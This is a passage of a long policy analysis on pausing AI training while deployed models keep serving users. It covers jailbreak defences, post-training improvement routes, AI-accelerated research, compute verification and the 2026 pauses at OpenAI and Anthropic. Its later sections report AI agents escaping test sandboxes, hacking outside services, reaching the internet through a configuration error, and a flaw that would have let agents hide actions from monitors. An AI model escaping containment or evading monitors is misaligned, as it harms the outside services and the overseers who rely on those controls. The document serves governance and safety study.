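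Users also find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to help with things its developer trained it to refuse. The company can quickly suspend accounts, block certain terms, or add a warning to the instructions that accompany every request, but these measures are easy to get round. For a stronger filter, it can use a classifier, a smaller model that reads requests and answers and stops the dangerous ones. This leaves the main model unchanged, but somebody has to train the classifier and retrain it as attackers adapt. The most thorough repair is to fine-tune the main model on many versions of the attack, each paired with a refusal, so that it also refuses versions nobody has tried yet.

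Companies increasingly use models as agents that operate other programs to carry out a task. When the maker of one of those programs renames a command, the agent's steps that use it start to fail. Engineers can usually write an adapter that translates the old command into the new one, so this is the easiest kind of upkeep to do without training.

An AI model's faults show up quickly in ordinary use, unlike those of a stored warhead. But every copy of a model has the same faults, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it wherever the model runs.

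### The repair exemption

A ban on all training would stop developers from retraining a model to resist a new attack, or even updating a classifier. They would have to rely on instructions and keyword filters, and if those failed, they could only restrict the service or withdraw it. Attackers would go on learning while the defences stayed much the same. Los Alamos was in a similar position in 1959, until Eisenhower allowed its hydronuclear experiments.

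An exemption for repairs would solve this but would be hard to enforce, because safety training and capability training use the same procedure with different examples. Training on refusals makes a model harder to misuse, while training on solved programming problems makes it better at programming.

Some repairs make a model both safer and more capable. If an agent sometimes deletes files it should have kept, training it to stop is a safety repair, but the repaired agent will also finish more of its tasks, and customers will trust it with longer ones. The same difficulty in separating repairs from upgrades arose with the W76 warhead, whose new fuze NNSA did not count as a new military capability.

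A regulator could test each model before and after a repair and refuse any repair that raised its scores. It would have to compare the repaired model with the model as it was when the freeze began. If the rule instead allowed each repair to add up to 1 per cent to the previous version's score, fifty repairs could raise the score by 64 per cent. The regulator would also need tests that developers could not manipulate, and capability scores depend heavily on how the tester runs the model.

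In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, list tools that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They treat restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference as separate abilities. One tool is a model that nobody can fine-tune to unlock new dangerous capabilities, which would make an exemption for repairs much safer. They rate its readiness as low, meaning that it lacks even a working prototype. Such a model might also be harder to repair.

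For now, developers decide for themselves what counts as safety work. For example, Anthropic's new waiting period before it uses a model for capability research exempts safety work as the company defines it. In the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches objects to the company setting that definition itself.

### Improvement without a new pretraining run

Developers have four main ways to get more out of a model they have already pretrained.

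In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass a test. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely.

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the output of another, usually to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. This lets a company run many more copies on the same chips, but it does not raise the highest capability available.

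Developers can also improve the harness, the software that surrounds a model. It chooses what text the model receives, runs the model's commands, stores notes and checks results. A hypothetical agent that gets each of a task's 50 steps right 98 per cent of the time would finish without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time. A better harness that caught half the mistakes would raise that to about 61 per cent without any change to the model.

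The last route is to spend more computation on each answer. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a single attempt has a 20 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 89 per cent. The user needs a way to tell which attempt is right, so the method works best on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Attempts by one model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real gain is smaller.

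Developers can combine these methods. They can run a model ten times on each problem, keep the correct answers and train the model on them, so that it succeeds more often on the first attempt. Then they can repeat the process with harder problems.

| Route | Changes parameters? | Would a pretraining ban stop it? | Would a ban on all training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Yes |
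| Distillation | Yes, usually those of a smaller model | No | Yes |
| Better harness | No | No | No |
| More computation per answer | No | No | No |

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most of the methods they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The gains can't simply be multiplied together, because they came from published results that were each measured on a different kind of task.

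Their estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long workings before they answer, combining two of the four routes. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared several curves with the record of four capability measures. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers were also releasing newly pretrained models over the same years, so this does not show how much models would improve without new pretraining, but it does suggest that post-training and computation per answer had become major sources of progress.

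The lawyer Nicholas Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that most rules for advanced AI used the size of a pretraining run to decide which models to cover, on the assumption that bigger runs were the main source of new capability. He warned that these rules would become less effective if developers found other ways to improve models. He also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which now looks premature because Anthropic was still preparing to pretrain a new model in late 2026. His warning still holds, since a rule based only on pretraining misses gains from other methods whether or not pretraining continues.

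The clearest recent example of the harness's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the text the model receives.

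The foundation is right to treat the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, because it tests every developer's model on the same harness. One could argue that the second harness only revealed an ability the model already had, but this matters little for a freeze, because users get the higher performance either way. One test does not show that a better harness would help as much elsewhere. Still, a regulator who measured a model on one harness at the start of a freeze could badly underestimate what its owner might later get from it.

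Refurbished warheads improved similarly, through parts the test moratorium did not cover, such as fuzes. But a harness, the software around a model, is easier to change than a fuze because engineers can rewrite it in days and install it for every user at once.

### Models that help to build their successors

Unlike a stored warhead, an AI model in service can help design its successor. Developers use their current models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so leaving a model in service also leaves part of the development programme running.

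Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were adding eight times as many lines a day as before AI tools began writing much of the code. It warned that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. Tom's Hardware reported that the speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and noted that the company's figures are unaudited.

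In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He claimed that progress had been "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

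Code counts and self-ratings are weak evidence of faster research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers' output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed. Controlled experiments have become difficult too. When METR (2026) tried to time software developers with and without AI, a growing number declined because they did not want to work without it. The developers who would have slowed down most without AI were probably missing, so the results understated its effect.

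METR staff then worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

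Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the index figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which could exaggerate the acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

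Outsiders cannot settle whether a doubling occurred, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. The case for a doubling is reasonable, but it rests more on METR's judgement than on evidence readers can check.

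### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but was not part of the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more training computation and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

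Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computation)

so if experimental computation stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times and the present one at perhaps ten, because the easiest ideas go first. Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded those replies as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

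The weakest assumption is that the computation used for experiments stayed the same. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but experimental computation is a separate quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produced far more ideas would give them more chips for testing those ideas. METR had tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli's correction reduces that share to less than half.

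His argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and the figures are not public. But the incentives are strong, and nobody disputes that ideas need testing. If he is right, limiting computation for experiments would slow development even while existing models kept helping researchers.

### Whether the process sustains itself

Some people expect AI research to become self-sustaining, with each improvement in the models speeding up research enough to produce a larger one. A simple version of this idea uses the arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that, with the number of chips fixed, a one-unit gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a further *r* units. If *r* is below 1, the effect dies out, and if it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something else runs short. Physicists can calculate the equivalent number for a plutonium assembly, but nobody has a good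 measurement of *r* for AI research.

Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study, considered what METR's findings imply for this question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate improvement in models recently produced a large increase in useful labour.
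2. More labour produces more research. He changed his view only slightly here. A doubling without an obvious shortage of computation rules out the strictest theories of a bottleneck, but computation could still become the limit later.
3. More research produces better models. He found some evidence that this stage is stronger too, since part of the recent progress came from research simply getting easier.

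He concluded that AI would take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but that runaway progress afterwards was far from inevitable.

Most evidence suggests that no self-sustaining process existed in autumn 2026. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly served as an assistant and seldom did research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In an earlier METR experiment, described by The Decoder, six models tried to beat the record in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful gains, and the apparent progress of two older models disappeared when METR checked it. Further gains were hard to find because the contest started from code that people had already improved dozens of times. Anthropic has since built stronger models.

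Anthropic's own filings are more ambiguous. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

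Cotra and thezvi both point out that a naive extrapolation leads to extremely capable AI within about a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. A single year of faster progress fits a runaway process and a one-off step to a higher speed equally well. Finding a doubling while people direct the work is a weaker result than finding a process that could continue without them.

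### What a freeze would leave running

AI research improves models only when somebody trains one. If a freeze stopped every training run, including small experiments, researchers and their AI assistants could still propose algorithms but could not test most of them. They could still improve harnesses and make models cheaper to run. Untested ideas would accumulate, and developers might try many of them at once when the freeze ended. A ban on only pretraining would let almost all model development continue, because developers could still test ideas at small scale and apply reinforcement learning to existing models.

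The start date of a freeze would matter more for AI than it did for warheads. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the recent acceleration were unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026. If a freeze had begun in November and counted every finished model as existing stock, Anthropic could have kept using these models as research assistants, though no customer had ever tried them. A rule that protected only released models would have avoided this but given developers a reason to release models early.

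Governments could also restrict what existing models do. Barnett and colleagues suggest adding a ban on algorithmic research to the written specifications that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, and they see no technical obstacle. Enforcement would be harder, because an engineer's request to make code run faster can look the same whether the aim is to serve customers more cheaply or to train the next model.

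## Stopping AI training while the same chips keep serving users

When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its warheads stayed in their depots, because testing was a separate activity at a separate site. AI training and inference can share the same building, power supply and chips, so a company can serve customers in the morning and train its next model on the same hardware in the afternoon.

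*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini "exactly like you do today". That is nearly right technically, though frozen models still need upkeep. It is much harder to prove to a regulator or a rival country that the chips still running only serve users.

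### Two jobs for one chip

A chip answers a request by running text through the model's parameters once for every fragment of the answer. In training, it also works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to an error. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a general-purpose AI chip can do either. Nvidia, the main maker of such chips, had 74 per cent of the market for inference chips, which answer requests, by mid-2026, according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026).

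Training a model and serving users can run on the same chips, but the chips communicate differently. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work on one model and have to combine their adjustments after every batch of data, which takes very fast links between them. A small group of chips can answer a user on its own. Heavy, regular traffic among thousands of chips is therefore the clearest sign of a large training run, but detecting it requires people or instruments inside the data centre.

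Reinforcement learning makes even this sign less reliable, because much of its computation is ordinary inference, in which the model attempts problems. A company could run these attempts on chips that appear to be serving customers and update the model's parameters on a much smaller cluster.

### How large a hidden run would be

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025. Its chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second but average 35 per cent of that, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The run then takes

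5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.35 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.43 × 10¹² chip-seconds

or about 16.5 million chip-days. The developer could finish in 100 days with 165,000 chips. If it owns a million chips and says that all of them serve users, it has to divert only a sixth.

These figures are in the right range for current models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At the speed assumed here, 100,000 chips would do about 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The true total is probably higher because newer chips are faster.

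Fithian argues that the scale helps enforcement, because an operator would find it very hard to train such a model while pretending that the chips were doing something else. He is probably right about a group that has to acquire 100,000 chips in secret. The owner of a million declared chips could hide the run more easily, because demand for inference rises and falls and a sixth of the fleet could pass for spare capacity. The owner could also train more slowly, using 5 per cent of the fleet for 11 months or 1 per cent for four and a half years.

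A cheater might not need a run of that size. Fine-tuning with 1 per cent of the computation would take 1,650 chips for 100 days, or about one chip in every 600. Reinforcement learning on a large model can take much more computation than that. An inspector who looked only for pretraining could miss both.

### Selling all computation to customers

The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed the simplest design for a halt in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The US government would order the leading AI companies to use all their computation for inference for outside customers and to leave idle any chips those customers didn't need. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check that the work described as customer inference really was. The group thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

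The rule bans all training runs, so auditors don't have to judge what each one is for. Companies keep their revenue and nobody needs new hardware, so the group believes the government could begin with almost no preparation.

The AI Futures Project identifies two main weaknesses. Companies could generate and store large amounts of training data before the rule took effect. Engineers could also keep making inference more efficient, so that the same chips ran more copies of a model. Neither would allow a company to train during the halt, but the stored data could make the next models arrive faster once the halt ended.

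A company could also get around the rule through its customers. It could have an outside firm use its model to generate training data or attempt problems, then buy back the graded results. It could also save logs of its customers' requests and train on them later. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on any data saved while serving customers. Smaller developers not covered by the rule could still buy answers from a leading model and train their own models on them.

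The rule would also prevent upkeep, including retraining a company's classifiers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models it as allowing no computation for capability or safety research. The paper also considers a variant in which the computation freed from capability research goes to safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to allow some safety work but doubts that a regulator could reliably distinguish it from capability research.

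For a longer slowdown, the group would have companies publish their safety research. Companies might spend at least 70 per cent of their computation on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and release nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for work that benefits its competitors. However, researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's best systems for fear of revealing how they work. The group would start the safety share at about 5 per cent while auditors settled which details companies could withhold. Under the full version, companies could still spend the last 5 per cent on capability research, so development would slow but not freeze.

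The complete halt suits an emergency lasting weeks or months, and the group calls it a stopgap.

### Training limits and a register of chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts training runs according to the number of operations:

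- above 10²⁴, a ban
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, approval and monitoring by the coalition
- below 10²², no restriction on scale

People could keep using current models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but nobody could train another model at their scale (about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, respectively). Developers could still build specialised systems, such as those that drive cars.

The coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and inspections. Its members would then move the chips into declared data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors with physical access would check what the declared chips were doing.

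The 16-chip limit is tight for a single site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 35 per cent utilisation 16 of them would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and about 2,800 years to finish the example run. But they could reach 10²² in three weeks, so the coalition would struggle to enforce the lower threshold. A hundred such sites, with about $50 million of chips in total, could reach 10²⁴ in three weeks if they could train together over the internet without losing speed. Developers cannot yet do that, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

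Inspectors could track new chips by watching the few factories involved in making them, which would be considerably easier than tracking chips that dealers have already sold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Scher and colleagues say the old chips must still be found, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total.

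A limit on training computation would not freeze capability by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would let developers get more from each permitted run. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more capable general models. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Governments could watch that many people, but a researcher can work on an algorithm without a data centre, so some violations would leave very little evidence.

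The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in service. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that if a model could already cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI has since found Astra to be extremely good at hacking, which makes a blanket exemption for existing models harder to defend. Developers could also use inference to get around the training limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can perform at the frontier if their owners use enough computation on each answer.

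### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday described it to Nautilus. They also summarised it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in an op-ed that Mint published in English and a Mexican newspaper in Spanish (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*). It would work in four steps:

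1. The United States and China, and preferably other countries, agree to stop making chips that can train new frontier models.
2. Factories make inference-only chips instead, which could be set to run only approved models.
3. Governments register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody trains on them.
4. Owners retire those chips as the new ones arrive.

Once the old chips were gone, the ban would depend mainly on the hardware. Holliday explains that inference-only chips restrict the operations that training requires, so even a large number of them could not train a new frontier model efficiently.

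Some of the technology exists. Google makes one version of its latest AI chip for large training runs and another for inference, according to Huxiu. But Google designed the second for fast, cheap inference, and a treaty would need a chip that even a determined owner would struggle to train on. The start-up Taalas goes further by etching a single model's parameters into the silicon. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that Taalas's first chip runs a small Meta model at nearly 17,000 tokens a second, and that the chipmaker AMD agreed in August to buy the company. Such chips have had limited appeal because developers replace their leading models so often, but Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause to make them more attractive.

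The same rigidity makes repairs difficult. The owner of a Taalas chip can add a small set of extra parameters, but any larger change needs a new chip, so a developer who found a serious fault in the model would have to rely on filters or replace the hardware. An inference-only chip that loaded approved parameters from memory would avoid this, but somebody would still have to train the repaired version on a training-capable chip. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. Developers could presumably make repairs there too, if the rules allowed it.

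The hardwired pause would be weakest in its first years, because new chips take years to design and make, and longer to displace older ones. Until then, the pause would depend on much the same inspections as the other designs. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that it might fail without a thorough census of existing chips. They also warn that the owners of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

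### What inspectors could check

The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the companies, backed by the government, should be enough for a halt within the United States. The United States and China would need stronger proof from each other. The group warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Users would then lose much of the service that a training-only pause is meant to protect.

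Researchers have suggested several technical checks that could avoid this:

- Re-running answers: the operator logs its requests and answers, and inspectors repeat a random sample with the approved model on a machine they trust. If the answers match, the chips did the work the operator claimed.
- Filling spare capacity: inspectors set calculations or memory tasks that use up whatever the logged inference leaves over, so that little remains for training.
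- Wiping memory: a training run keeps a constantly changing copy of the model in the chips' memory. Frequent wipes would destroy its progress, while inference could resume once the operator reloaded the approved parameters.
- Limiting connections: slow links between groups of chips would hinder large training runs but leave most inference unaffected.

How well these measures would work is uncertain. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sets three thresholds, of which a system must meet at least one. The checks on spare capacity must account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, the wipes must happen every few minutes, or re-running answers must cut the room for hidden data below 0.01 per cent. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these. Even meeting the first threshold would only slow training, because the unexplained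 5 per cent of a million-chip fleet could still finish the example run in 11 months.

Limits on connections between chips are no further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to keep communication with chips outside an approved group below one gigabyte a second. Nobody makes chips with such limits built in, and training methods that need less communication are improving quickly.

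Proving that the chips ran only inference might not be enough, since a model that serves users can also help with AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running classifiers over every user's requests and the model's answers to detect such work. Because inference needs few chips, a secret research project could use a small unmonitored cluster. Inspectors would have to cover virtually all clusters to be confident of catching such projects. Reading every request would also intrude on users' privacy. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors for sensitive checks, because inspectors could wipe the auditors' memories afterwards.

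Human inspectors could start sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to AI companies and permission to read their messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would use monitoring systems that the companies already run, so they wouldn't have to wait for new technology. They could also catch violations that leave no trace in the chips, such as plans to train later. But each country would have to show its rival the inner workings of its most valuable companies, and the two have never agreed to anything like such inspections for AI.

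Fithian accepts that the verification tools need more time. His case for a workable pause therefore depends heavily on the size of frontier training runs, and they may not stay as large as they are now.

### How falling costs wear down the threshold

Seismometers can detect large underground nuclear explosions from far away, but training runs have no comparable signature. Training runs and busy inference services both use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so a satellite image or a power meter shows only that a data centre is heavily used. Nuclear test monitors face similar ambiguity mainly with the smallest experiments, near the zero-yield standard, whereas in AI it affects even the largest training runs.

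The size of the violation inspectors must look for has also changed less in the nuclear case. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold a year. The table applies that rate to the example run and shows how the draft treaty would treat that run.

| Years after the halt | Operations needed to match the original run | Chips needed for 100 days | Status under the draft treaty |
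|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165,000 | Banned |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 18,400 | Banned |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,040 | Banned |
| 6 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 227 | Needs approval |
| 8 | 7.6 × 10²² | 25 | Needs approval |
| 10 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 3 | Below the monitoring threshold |

After about eight and a half years, the 16 chips that the draft treaty lets anyone keep outside monitored sites could match the original training run in 100 days. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

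Progress in reducing the computation that AI models need would probably slow during a halt, because past progress came while researchers had growing numbers of chips on which to test their ideas. A single new idea could also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

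A cheat would also gain little by matching the original run while everyone could still use the model it produced. The cheat would need to go beyond it, and a run ten times as large would move each row of the table back by about two years. That helps in a five-year pause but much less in a ten-year one. Eichengreen and colleagues say their pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a pause that long would be very hard to sustain unless governments also restricted research or had retired nearly all training-capable chips by then.

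During the pause, companies would keep buying chips to serve more users. If the million-chip fleet grew to four million, the original run would take only 4 per cent of it for 100 days, even with no gain in efficiency. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem for a pause agreed between the United States and China. As both countries' fleets grow, either one could secretly train to the frozen frontier in less time, leaving the other less time to react. The pause is supposed to last five years, but in the model cooperation lasts about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much as assumed, and never starts if it costs twice as much.

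*How to Catch a GPU* gives a more optimistic assessment of chip tracking. It finds that tracking becomes less effective as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but does not suddenly fail at any particular number. Secret factories cannot yet make frontier AI chips, and if tracking failed, governments could stop the few existing plants from producing more. That would keep the number of chips from growing, but also limit how many people the frozen models could serve.

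## The AI developers' pauses of 2026 and the problem of rivals

In 2026 two leading American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each halted part of its training while customers kept using its models. No government ordered these halts.

| Halt | Dates | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, products | A hacking incident, and the growing hacking ability of a new model |
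| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Riskier reinforcement learning environments, outside tests of hacking ability | Other training, products | Safety and security |
| OpenAI, September | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal tool use by its most capable models | Products | A model reached the internet without permission |
| Anthropic, pretraining | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Other research, products | Better security and alignment |
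| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Announced on 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | Safety research with the new model, all research with older ones | A first step towards limiting how fast AI improves AI |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's two-week pause in August 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own risk scale. During the pause, staff strengthened the environments in which models train, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning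 run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The technology site tbreak noted that OpenAI's service hosted in the United Arab Emirates kept running an older model, GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's pause covered some inference as well as training. Immediately after the July attack, the company stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then checked the workloads one at a time and gave priority to safety research when moving work to the new environments. A rule that exempted all inference would have missed some of the activity that worried OpenAI most.

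The safeguards added lasting overhead. OpenAI estimated that its new automated monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the inference it checked. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The September pause followed another containment failure, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, which must be a slip for 20 September. OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, puts the restart on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

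This pause was broader than the one in August. It covered training, testing and any inference in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). When OpenAI resumed, it described what had restarted as reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which implies that customers had kept their service. For 11 days, therefore, OpenAI stopped training its best models and largely stopped using them as research assistants, a use that a ban on training alone would have allowed.

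To decide whether it could restart frontier training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression program that much web software uses, and its maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

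On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other hazardous industries use, an "aspirational north star".

Outsiders saw only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI did not disclose the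 restart until 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, between its two pauses, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding back a finished model does the reverse of a training-only pause, because customers go without the new model while its owner may still be able to use it internally.

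### What Anthropic held back

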